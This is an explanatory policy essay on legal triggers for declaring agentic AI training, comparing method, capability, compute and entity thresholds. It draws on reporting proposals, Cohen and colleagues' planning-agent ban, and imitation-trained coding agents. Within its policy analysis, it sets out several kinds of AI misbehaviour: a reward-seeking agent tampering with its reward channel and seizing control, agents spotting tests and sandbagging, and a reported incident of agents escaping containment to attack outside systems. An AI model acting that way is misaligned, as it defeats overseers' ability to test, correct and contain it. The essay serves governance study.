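# Triggers for declaring agentic AI training, by method or by capability

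## What a training declaration is and what can trigger one

A training declaration is a notice that an AI developer gives a public authority about a model it is training or plans to train. A law that requires this notice creates a declaration duty. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the US Commerce Department to impose one on companies building the most powerful models, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe have since written or proposed others.

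Every duty to declare training needs a trigger, the fact that determines who must file. Some proposals apply the duty specifically to agentic training, which teaches a model to pursue goals over many steps, usually with tools, and with little human direction. The trigger can be the training method or the resulting capability. Both are awkward to use because developers can change or rename a method, and nobody can test a capability until training has produced it.

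### How a text model becomes an agent

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of data, a stage called pretraining. All later training is called post-training. Developers usually do part of it by showing the model requests paired with good answers, which it learns to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempt instead of copying an answer, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

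Textbook reinforcement learning, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, is a loop between an agent and an environment. The agent observes a state *s* and picks an action *a* according to its policy π_θ, a rule for choosing actions that depends on adjustable numbers θ. The environment then moves to a new state according to its transition function *T*, and a reward function *R* returns a reward *r*. Training adjusts θ so that the agent collects more reward. When a language model serves as the policy, the prompt describes the state and the model's answer is the action.

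The number of times the model acts in each training episode matters a great deal for declarations. In early reinforcement learning on language models, the model gave one answer and received one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reserves the word "agentic" for training in which the model makes a sequence of decisions in a changing environment that it can only partly observe, and so acquires planning, tool use and memory. The environments are working software. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a process in which the model issues a tool call, reads the result and acts again, and the developer can reward the finished task or the steps along the way.

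For example, a model learning to repair software reads a bug report, opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failure message and edits again. It may be rewarded only when the tests pass. After many episodes, it has learned habits that no one specified, such as checking its work before it stops.

An agent also needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A good scaffold can turn a model with no agentic training into a rough agent. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of producing a tool-using model into prompting alone, supervised learning from examples, and learning from rewards, and only the last of these is reinforcement learning.

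### What a developer declares, and to whom

The most detailed plan for such a filing was a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out the executive order. It would have required reports from any US company or person conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations (individual computer calculations, also called FLOP), or planning one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

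The filing had two stages. Each quarter the developer would send an email that merely identified its planned activities, so that a notice due on April 15 would list everything planned until October 15. The Bureau would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover four topics:

- the training itself, under way or planned, and the physical and cyber security around it
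- who owns and holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws
- anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security

A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters. The Bureau expected zero to 15 companies to qualify and estimated that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. It promised to keep their answers confidential.

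The Bureau's reasons came from the statute it relied on, the Defense Production Act, which concerns military supply. It wanted to know which American firms could build these models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, how well companies guarded them, and what an adversary might do with similar ones. For these reasons it was interested in test results on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. None of this depended on whether a model had learned by reward or by example, and the trigger did not distinguish between the two. The Bureau had not finalized the rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

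IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the abstract of a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, makes a broader case for reporting. It argues that developers hold safety-critical information that outsiders lack, and that policymakers who receive it can write better-targeted rules. A report filed at release would satisfy that argument. The case for an earlier report rests on what can go wrong during the training run. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) points to precautions that only help if they are in place during training, above all security against theft of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to outside customers. Both points matter more for agentic training, because the model is already acting on working software while it learns.

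A declaration aimed at agentic training would need questions that the Commerce proposal did not spell out. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), written before language-model agents were common, is an early guide to what those questions might be. It proposes that designers document the choices behind a reinforcement learning system, including the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the system takes consequences into account. In its example, a recommendation system with a longer horizon starts to respond to what keeps content creators on the platform, as well as viewers. The paper treats a longer horizon as neither good nor bad in itself, but says it calls for more oversight. For a language-model agent, the comparable choices to document would probably be the environments and tools used in training, what earned a reward, how long the episodes ran, and when a human had to approve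 an action.

### Four kinds of trigger

A method trigger applies when a developer uses a named training technique. A hypothetical clause might read, "A developer shall notify the authority before it trains a model by reinforcement learning on tasks that require ten or more successive tool calls." The closest serious proposal, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), goes well beyond notification. It would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and put strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

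A capability trigger applies when a model can do a certain thing or scores above a set level on a test of it. For example, Executive Order 14110 defined a covered model in part as one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security.

A compute trigger applies when training uses more than a set number of operations. The clause in the Commerce proposal reads, "Conducting any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". Under the proposal, one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations.

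An entity trigger applies because of the developer's size, regardless of what it is training. An invented example is the clause "A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million last year shall report its training runs each quarter."

Legislators can combine these triggers, using "or" to cover more training or "and" to cover less. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, describes a different kind of trigger. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats any chemical missing from an official inventory as new, and an AI law could likewise cover any model of a kind that regulators do not yet understand. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI agents, proposes that regulators look at the sequences of actions that an agent carries out on its own.

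Most existing laws use compute as the trigger and do not single out agentic training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that AI-specific thresholds were primarily compute thresholds as of January 2025, citing 10^26 operations in the executive order and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. A year later, Brundage and colleagues listed compute, revenue and spending as the common choices and explained that these imperfect proxies are preferred because they are easier to administer and companies can predict whether they will be covered. The Commerce proposal defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. Agentic training would therefore have counted toward the compute total, as reinforcement learning explicitly does under some newer American laws, but a developer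 below the threshold could have trained agents without filing anything.

### The timing problem

The facts behind the four triggers become available at different times. A developer knows its method before the run, because someone has to build the environments and decide what earns a reward. It can also estimate compute beforehand. Heim describes calculating the figure from the model's design and the amount of training data, and observes that companies already do this to budget for runs that cost millions of dollars. Revenue figures are available at any time, but they give no information about a particular run.

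The authority cares most about a model's capability, but this is the last thing it can learn. The Institute for Law and AI notes that testers generally cannot measure capability until a model exists, which makes it hard to regulate development by capability, although a rule could still apply between the end of training and release. This nearly rules out capability as a trigger for a declaration due before training ends.

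Drafters have tried to use forecasts to judge capability before training. A version of California's vetoed bill SB 1047, from May 2024, covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Under this approach, an authority that suspects a developer of failing to file must prove what the developer ought to have expected. Testing intermediate versions of a model during the run is another partial remedy, but by then the training that the developer was supposed to declare has already started.

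Agentic training also makes it less clear what counts as "before the run". Heim's calculation suits pretraining, where the data exist in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own practice material, and a developer may continue as long as scores keep rising, so an early estimate is probably less firm. Brundage and colleagues also describe developers continuing to post-train systems after release, often without giving outside assessors early access. A law has to specify whether each of these updates is a new run, part of the old one, or neither.

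### The chain of proxies

Compute is an attractive trigger because developers can count it, but legislators are concerned with risk. The Institute for Law and AI describes compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Either proxy can fail independently, so a definition based on compute can stop serving its purpose.

The first link holds because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more compute to train them. It weakens whenever developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute. There is a precedent in American export controls, which in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the Institute judges that the controls were ineffective at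 best for several years.

The first link has an additional weakness for agents. Early rules relied on pretraining compute, which Brundage and colleagues cite as an example of a proxy going wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering have since grown in relative importance. Compute used while answering is not counted in a training total. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes recent capability gains as coming increasingly from post-training, which suggests the shift is continuing.

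The second link, from capability to risk, fails in both directions. A highly capable model may pose little danger, and the Institute considers the ability to exclude such models the main advantage of defining the category directly by risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that a specialized model may also be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. The executive order addressed this by setting a much lower compute threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Measuring risk directly would avoid the problem, but risk is even harder to measure than capability.

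A method trigger is also a proxy, though it sits outside this chain. Cohen and colleagues worry that a capable long-term planner has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and they think tests are unlikely to reveal this disposition. The training method serves as a proxy for it. That proxy could be reliable even if compute is a poor proxy for capability, or the reverse.

How much a faulty proxy matters depends on what the trigger sets off. Heim wants compute thresholds to prompt further scrutiny, not to settle how the law treats a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly proposes compute as a first filter, with capability and risk thresholds informing decisions such as whether development may go ahead. A declaration is closer to a first filter than to such a decision. An unnecessary filing takes some staff time, which is a much smaller harm than losing a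 model to a mistaken ban. A missed filing is more serious than an unnecessary one because the authority will not know that it has missed anything.

### Relabeling and underperformance

The standing objection to method triggers is that a developer can relabel its training, describing or redesigning it so that the trigger no longer covers it. This can be done without lying. If the trigger names reinforcement learning, for example, a developer can instead collect recordings of successful agents and train a model to copy them, which is supervised learning. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a small number of demonstrations made training converge faster, but that reinforcement learning remained essential for agents to cope with tasks unlike those they had practiced. This suggests that a developer who gave up reinforcement learning altogether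 would end up with a less capable agent. One who only used less of it might lose little capability, since the paper also found that a mixture of the two gave the best results under a fixed budget.

People can also disagree in good faith about what the terms mean. The same paper describes confusion over which methods are true multi-turn learning and which are single-turn methods adapted to look like it. If specialists cannot agree on that boundary, a company's lawyer can easily interpret the clause in a way that excludes the company.

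The corresponding objection to capability triggers is underperformance, or sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability on a test. The developer may cause this, for instance by testing with a poor scaffold or too few attempts, or the model itself may do worse than it could. Heim argues that a developer who wants to stay under a compute threshold has to use less compute and generally ends up with a weaker model, while one who wants to stay under a benchmark threshold can lower the score and keep the general ability. Testers can counter underperformance through elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance, but no one can be certain that a given effort was enough. Two teams acting in good faith can also get results on opposite sides of the threshold if they test the same model with different scaffolds.

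## The proposal to control long-term planning agents by how they are trained

In April 2024, the journal *Science* published the fullest case for regulating agents by their training. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who works on how people could keep control of very advanced agents, wrote it with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Noam Kolt. Cohen and colleagues propose a ban on certain agents, backed by a reporting duty, because they expect the most dangerous agents to pass their safety tests. A declaration duty is much milder than a ban, but the same concern bears directly on whether method or capability should trigger it.

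### What the ban would cover

The ban concerns "long-term planning agents". The host of the Center for AI Policy podcast read out the definition when he interviewed Cohen in September 2024. Such an agent is "an algorithm designed to produce plans", and it prefers plan A to plan B when it expects plan A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Cohen's central example was a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon, but the definition would also cover a program that searches through possible plans and picks the best one, even if it had never learned from reward.

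Cohen and colleagues would ban only "sufficiently capable" agents. To decide which agents qualify, they would treat systems as dangerously capable "if they are trained with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities", but they do not say how much is enough. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that training compute is the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest.

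In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen described how a regulator might fill the gap. It would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and kind of training needed to produce them. It would set the legal threshold low enough that no system below it could plausibly have those capabilities. Cohen guessed at "10 to the 20 something" operations, or perhaps 10 to the 30-something, and called the measure crude. He would exempt systems below the threshold and systems that purely imitate people, because he thinks a perfect imitator of humans would be only about as competent as a human.

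The proposal uses a combined trigger. The ban would cover an agent only if it is a long-term planner and was produced with a very large amount of training. An enormous model that only copies human text would be outside the ban, and so would a small planning program.

Cohen and colleagues call for mandatory reporting and production controls to stop people from building such agents unlawfully. Computing hardware is the obvious resource to control, and Cohen suggested export controls on it as an interim step. To apply the ban, a regulator would need reports of the planned compute and of the same design choices that a declaration of agentic training would document.

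### Why an agent that seeks reward might remove people

The argument starts from how a reinforcement learning agent learns what it is supposed to do. Suppose a company trains an agent to run an online shop, and the agent's daily reward is the profit recorded by the company's accounting system. The agent learns that its reward goes up when it sells more, but the reward would also go up if someone altered the accounting system to record a higher profit. Until someone tampers with the records, the agent's experience is equally consistent with reward following profit and with reward following whatever the accounting system records.

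Cohen worked through what a very capable agent would do about this in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, and he summarized its assumptions for the Center for AI Policy:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can.
2. It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs to get.
3. It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring high reward.
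4. Experimenting with that channel is not extremely expensive.
5. There are actions available that would lead to a successful takeover.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent has reason to try tampering, and if tampering works, it can set its reward to the maximum. People would presumably notice and correct the accounts, so the agent's reward is safe only if they are unable to do so. Once the agent has secured control, its remaining incentive is to make interruption less likely. The probability of interruption never reaches zero, so the agent can always use more energy and resources to reduce it. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

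A calculation with invented numbers shows why the length of the agent's horizon matters in this argument. Suppose ordinary work earns a reward of 0.8 per step. An attempt to seize control earns nothing for the first 100 steps, then has a 0.9 probability of earning 1 per step for the rest of the episode and otherwise earns nothing. Over an episode of *T* steps, ordinary work earns 0.8*T* and the attempt earns an average of 0.9(*T* − 100). The attempt is better when *T* is greater than 900, so on average an agent earns more by working in a 500-step episode and by attempting to seize control in a 5,000-step one. If the chance of success were below 0.8, the attempt would not be worthwhile at any horizon.

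Cohen has designed an agent around this point. His "boxed myopic" agent talks to a person in a sealed room and maximizes only its reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens, so it gains nothing by changing the outside world. He believes people could build it, but it would be inconvenient for many businesses because it cannot interact quickly with the economy. Cohen's talk abstract *The loss of control of AI* (2026) adds two other remedies, human imitation and pessimism. A pessimistic agent judges an action by the worst outcome it considers plausible. All three remedies appear to make systems less capable, so he expects a race to the bottom unless countries coordinate.

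The main objection is that the proposal misdescribes reinforcement learning. *Existential risks from AI?*, a 2024 blog post published the same month as the *Science* article, uses the definition from psychology, in which a reward is whatever makes a response more likely next time. The post argues that the learner need not value or seek rewards. It also argues that an engineer could add a sense of self-interest, but the system would do its job no better and might do it worse.

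This objection has some force for current language models. Training uses reward to adjust a model's weights, which doesn't imply that the finished model wants reward. Cohen partly agrees about these models, telling the podcast that chatbots trained with human feedback are technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that owe most of their ability to imitating text. He is concerned about stronger agents. He expects an agent that investigates with an open mind what brings reward to perform better in a complicated world, which would give developers a reason to build one. Neither the blog post nor the interview offers an experiment that would settle whether training produces such agents.

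Cohen also concedes that an agent can meet the definition without being dangerous. Some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he says that nobody knows how to reliably make them that way. A ban would therefore stop some good systems, which he accepts. A weaker version of the argument could justify a duty to declare, because an unnecessary filing is a small burden.

### Why tests might not reveal the danger

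A tester who wants to know whether an agent would escape has to give it a chance to escape, and it might succeed. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty of testing. The usual answer is to fake the chance by putting the agent in a simulation where its actions have no real effect. If the agent tries to break out, the developer sees the attempt and shuts the agent down.

Cohen expects this to work only until an agent recognizes the simulation. Such an agent could work out that it will be released only if it passes, and so would behave well until then. He told the Center for AI Policy podcast that researchers might publish hundreds of successful papers on the technique over several years, and that we would learn nothing from them about agents able to spot a test. Osogami describes a simpler way to pass, in which the agent behaves harmlessly until a fixed date by which it expects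 to be in use.

Cohen argues that using other AI systems as overseers does not solve the problem either, because an agent powerful enough to take control of its own reward could set the overseers' rewards to the maximum too.

A 2026 incident supports part of Cohen's argument. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes how more than 1,200 agents broke out of a frontier developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems to pass a test. The developer did not notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The test environment failed to contain the agents, as Cohen would have predicted. But the agents misbehaved during the test instead of pretending to be harmless, and people found out, though only through a real attack. The incident is good evidence that testing capable agents is dangerous, but rather weak evidence that they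 will pretend to be harmless when tested.

### What this means for a trigger

These arguments concern tests of what an agent *would* do, but a capability trigger depends on what it *can* do, which is usually easier to find out. For example, a tester can establish that a model can break into a server without learning whether it would do so unasked. So the difficulty of testing for bad intentions does not by itself rule out capability triggers.

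An agent that expects a high score to bring restrictions has the same reason to hide its ability as to hide its intentions, which counts against triggers based on capability tests. Those triggers may also come too late, because Cohen holds that people should not build agents capable of escape at all if they cannot validly test them. If either point is right, the authority needs a trigger that does not wait for test results.

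Both halves of the proposal can supply a trigger for declaration, since a developer knows its training objective and can estimate its compute before the run. Osogami cites a rule of thumb that puts a language model's training compute at six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 4 × 10^25 operations. The rule covers only pretraining.

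Compute use is easier to check than what the agent was rewarded for. Heim points out that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify compute use without seeing a developer's proprietary details. A cloud provider has no comparable way to check what earned the reward, so the authority would have to rely on the developer's records and honesty.

The regulator also has to rely on tests when it sets the compute line. To estimate how much training produces a dangerous capability, it has to test earlier models to learn what they could do. Those models are weaker and presumably worse at deceiving testers, which makes this less of a problem, but the line would still be only as reliable as the test results and the extrapolation from them.

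### The definition clause by clause

Cohen said a government could carry out the ban by writing the definition into law and choosing proxies for capability. The definition would probably need considerable redrafting first.

It is unclear which software "an algorithm" refers to. Osogami describes agents in which a language model handles individual steps while a separate controller breaks up the task or searches among candidate plans. The controller does the planning, and a programmer could write it without training anything. The two together arguably fit the definition, but there is no agentic training run to declare, and the compute used in the search does not count as training compute.

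The phrase "designed to" can be read in two ways. The first reading depends on the developer's purpose. A company that rewards a model for finishing software tasks of 300 steps could say, perhaps sincerely, that it designed a more helpful coding assistant, and the authority would have to prove otherwise from internal documents. The second depends on what the training rewarded, so the same company is covered if 300 steps is long enough. Cohen's remarks fit the second reading better, since he described long-horizon agents as systems optimized for competence at long-term goals. A drafter who wanted that reading could replace "designed to" with "trained with an objective that rewards". That wording would miss a model that learned to plan without being rewarded for it, as might happen when a model learns agentic skills by imitation.

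Taken literally, the clause "prefer plan A over plan B when it expects" requires the agent to compare plans and hold expectations about them. A program that scores ten candidate plans and keeps the best does this. Long-horizon reinforcement learning is supposed to be the central case, but a language model trained that way may produce the next action without ever listing alternatives. The clause makes sense only if it means that the agent behaves *as if* it compared plans, and an authority would need an agreed way to show that. The literal reading is also too broad in one respect, because it counts software that picks a ten-year investment schedule for a power company as a long-term planning agent. Only the capability condition keeps that software out of the ban.

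The phrase "a given goal" would have to include goals that users supply, or the clause would miss most commercial agents. A company might train an agent for one goal, such as profit, but an assistant receives a new goal with each request.

The definition gives no number or unit for "over a long time horizon". The phrase refers to the planning horizon, which differs from the time horizon that evaluators report (the length of task a model can complete). In textbook reinforcement learning, the designer sets the planning horizon with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 gives about 100 steps and γ = 0.999 gives about 1,000. Without discounting, the horizon is the length of the episode.

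A regulator could therefore set a number of steps, but one step might be a keystroke and another an order for a thousand machines. A limit in hours would be no better, because an agent can do in one hour what takes a person a week. The earlier calculation suggests that there is no natural cutoff either, because the horizon at which seizing control becomes worthwhile depends on how hard it is and how likely it is to succeed. Any limit would be a judgment, and developers could train just below it. Training below the limit might still reduce the risk, since Cohen's myopic agent relies on a shorter horizon, unless the agent generalizes to longer tasks than those it practiced.

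A chat model that later goes through agentic training is the hardest case, and probably the most common one. After pretraining, it imitates text and falls outside the definition. Training it on feedback about single answers makes it a reinforcement learner in Cohen's technical sense, but its horizon is only one reply. If the developer then rewards it for completing tasks that take hundreds of tool calls, it plausibly becomes a long-term planning agent, provided that an afternoon's work counts as "long". The model may not meet the definition until this late stage, which uses much less compute than pretraining, so the ban would work only if the earlier compute counted as well.

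Cohen's remarks about imitation make this case more serious. He thinks that predicting human text may require abilities well beyond those of the people who wrote it, and that retraining the model toward another objective might bring out those abilities, although he is unsure how easy that would be. If he is right, a strong pretrained model is itself one of the resources needed to build a dangerous agent, and a regulator would want to know about it before anyone starts agentic training. Draft treaties that cap computation after pretraining address a similar concern.

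### Osogami's alternative: count what the agent does alone

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research in Tokyo agrees with Cohen and colleagues that long-term planning agents could be catastrophic and finds their case for never building them compelling, but he disagrees about what regulators should measure. He thinks much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from compute that a training total leaves out, such as the compute it uses to search through many possible plans. He does not think limiting the compute an agent uses while working would solve the problem, partly because results from one run can feed into another and because some agents keep learning as they operate, so nobody can say where a run begins or ends.

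He proposes to regulate agents by how far they operate autonomously, regardless of how developers build them. The designers first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself, so the remaining danger comes from long combinations of harmless-looking actions. Under his basic rule, an agent may take *T* actions in a row without a human once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk from any ordinary starting circumstances. He suggests counting only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and not internal reasoning. When several agents work together, the regulator would count their joint actions.

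A developer or deployer would submit three things:

- the set of actions that the agent may take by itself
- the longest sequence allowed before a human must intervene, and how the developer counts it
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as past performance and test results

The authority would then decide whether the agent may go into use. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, and that the law could penalize developers who do not comply.

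The main advantage of this approach is that the same limit would apply whether an agent learned by reward or by imitation. It also replaces the vague term "long-term" with a number. But developers could weaken the limit through their definition of an action. An agent can write a script that performs a thousand operations and then run it with a single command. If the command counts as one action, the limit does little to restrict the agent. Osogami expects developers to define actions sensibly because they want useful agents, but that same aim gives them a motive to count many operations as one action. A person who approves everything without reading it could also keep an agent running far beyond its limit.

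The evidence requirement is a deeper problem. Osogami accepts that an agent may recognize a test, or behave well until a date when it expects to be free. Such an agent would produce a spotless record at limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 actions, and the authority would raise the limit each time. The cap would still usefully restrict the damage the agent could do at each stage, but good behavior under it would not show that the next stage was safe.

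As a trigger for a training declaration, the proposal also comes late, because the submission is for a decision about deployment. Developers decide before a run roughly how many outside actions an episode may contain, so a law could instead require a notice when that number passes a limit. This would be a method trigger with a numerical threshold, and it would have the same counting problem. Osogami calls his proposal a baseline, wants to keep training compute as one part of a wider system, and lists which actions to count as an open question.

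### A disclosure duty that names a practice

A more recent American proposal names a specific practice without making it the trigger. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). President Trump had set up an AI task force that month under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to make recommendations. The task force was also considering mandatory reporting, with a focus on incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). ARI wants firms to provide information regularly, not only after something has gone wrong.

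ARI had worked out such a duty two months earlier. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would require developers to file confidential quarterly disclosures on how far AI has automated their research and development, and to report any material change within four business days. The filings would focus on auditable metrics and the state of human oversight. ARI singles out automated research and development as the practice most likely to let AI development outpace the government's schedule for reviewing safety standards. The duty would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

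The duty to file has a combined compute and entity trigger. It applies to any developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, whether or not the developer automates research. Automating research determines what goes in the filing.

The same arrangement would suit agentic training. A covered developer would describe its agentic training each quarter, whether it called the method reinforcement learning, distillation or something new. The description could still be misleading, but the developer could not avoid filing by renaming the method, and an examiner could compare the filing with the company's records. The drawback is that a developer that spends $60 million on training would file nothing, however autonomous its agents are. ARI wants the regulator to revise the compute threshold on a fixed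 cycle and eventually to adopt a definition based on capability.

Someone still has to decide what the named practice includes. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from AI systems that truly improve themselves. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, objects that policy is starting to treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, although the field has long done this. But the essay supports laws that keep humans in practical control of AI development.

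The objection is stronger against a ban than against a disclosure requirement. If nearly every large developer uses AI in its research, a ban on the practice would stop ordinary work, while quarterly reports would show how the amount of use was changing. Companies already publish such figures. National Law Review cites one developer's claims that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code it added in May 2026 and led 26 percent of its research and development tasks that August. But the developer chose what counts as "leading" a task, so an authority that wanted to compare companies would have to define the measure itself.

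## Teaching a model to act on its own without reinforcement learning

A trigger based on reinforcement learning misses any model that learned by copying another agent, and researchers regularly train models this way. In software-repair experiments from 2025 and 2026, most of the improvement came from copying, and reinforcement learning then added a few points.

### How a model learns from another agent's transcripts

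The model learns from transcripts of an agent at work, which researchers call trajectories. According to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a trajectory contains a system message, a task description, and the agent's actions in order, each with the environment's response. The agent that produced the trajectory is the teacher, and the model that copies it is the student. Training a student on a teacher's output is called distillation.

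Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, describe the whole process for software repair:

1. They gathered about 27,700 programming problems from four public collections. Each came with tests that show whether a repair works.
2. Two teacher models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, tried each problem between 3 and 12 times in an isolated copy of the software. The researchers recorded the teachers' reasoning and every command.
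3. They threw out failed attempts, transcripts longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, and any with malformed commands. They also dropped problems that the teachers always solved or never solved.
4. They trained the student to predict each token the teacher wrote, given everything that came before it. The environment's responses did not count toward the score, because the student needs to learn what to do and not what a test program will print.

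For each token, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's choice. If *p* is 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39, and if training raises *p* to 0.5, it falls to about 0.69. The student never has to attempt a task during this training.

Song and colleagues then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the student did attempt the tasks. It tried each problem four times, and each attempt earned 1 if its repair passed all the tests and 0 if it did not. An attempt that ran out of time earned 0.5 if its unfinished repair passed. Each attempt's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If one attempt succeeded and three failed, the success had an advantage of 1 and each failure had −1/3, so training made the choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely.

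Some methods are hard to classify as either imitation or reinforcement learning. In rejection fine-tuning, a model attempts tasks and is then trained to imitate its attempts that had good outcomes. Selecting attempts by outcome works like a reward, but the training step is ordinary imitation. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) tests on-policy distillation, in which a student model acts in the environment and a teacher model supplies probabilities for each next token. The student learns from its own actions, as in reinforcement learning, but it learns to match the teacher rather than to earn a reward. The reason for trying this method was technical, since training a model directly on agent tasks can weaken its other abilities and on-policy distillation might preserve them. A developer could therefore end up outside a reinforcement learning trigger without having considered the trigger.

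### What imitation achieved on software repair

Most of these experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A repair succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and no others break.

Song and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, which solved 6.2 percent of the problems. Imitation raised its score to 57.8 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4 percent. Imitation therefore accounts for 51.6 of the 55.2 points gained, though the starting score was measured with a different scaffold, which may explain part of the first jump. Reinforcement learning helped a model with 4 billion parameters more, raising its score from 27.6 to 33.4 percent.

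If a trigger named only reinforcement learning, the developer would have to declare the small model, which solves a third of the problems, but not the larger one, which solves 57.8 percent after training by imitation alone.

Choosing the transcripts well raised the score as much as reinforcement learning did. When Song and colleagues kept the problems that the teachers always solved, the imitation model scored 54.2 percent, 3.6 points lower than when they left them out. Reinforcement learning later added 3.6 points. They put the training set at about 60,000 examples, but their table of data sources adds up to 12,567 transcripts. The figures would roughly agree if they counted each transcript once for each of the five passes through the data.

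The advantage of reinforcement learning nearly disappeared when the models had eight tries at each problem and a separate model picked the most promising repair. The imitation model then solved 70.2 percent and the one with reinforcement learning 70.8 percent, a difference too small to mean much. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) repeated 78 experimental setups with three random seeds each and found that scores typically varied by about 1.2 points from chance alone. By that standard, the 3.6-point gain from reinforcement learning on a single attempt is probably real.

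Shen and colleagues, a small team led from the Allen Institute for AI, trained an agentic model without reinforcement learning. They gave a teacher model a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction to fix a certain type of bug near it. The teacher made a change, wrote it up as a request, and then tried to reproduce the change from the request alone. The researchers compared the two versions line by line instead of running tests. Transcripts that failed this comparison were about as useful for training as those that passed, at least up to 7,400 examples. A drafter could not reliably identify agentic training by looking for a signal of success or failure, because this training worked without one.

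Several groups have trained agents from the same starting model, Qwen3-32B, which makes a rough comparison possible. *SWE-Lego* (2026) also used only imitation.

| Agent built on Qwen3-32B | Added training | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 24.4% |
| SkyRL-Agent | Reinforcement learning | 39.4% |
| DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning | 42.2% |
| SERA-32B | Imitation of 25,224 transcripts | 49.5% |
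| SWE-Lego | Imitation of about 18,000 transcripts | 52.6% |

The comparison isn't controlled, since the agents used different scaffolds and training problems. It also doesn't show that imitation is better in general, because the imitation models had a stronger agent to learn from, while the models that used reinforcement learning had to discover good behavior themselves. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a model without a teacher, which began with rejection fine-tuning and reached 39.0 percent after more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

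Imitation was also cheap. Shen and colleagues spent about $2,000 and 40 GPU days, including generating the transcripts, to beat earlier fully open agents. They estimate it would cost about $9,000 to match Devstral-Small-2, a strong open model that scored 50.0 percent under the same conditions. They also calculate that their method matches SkyRL-Agent at one twenty-sixth of the cost of reinforcement learning, which needs software environments running throughout training.

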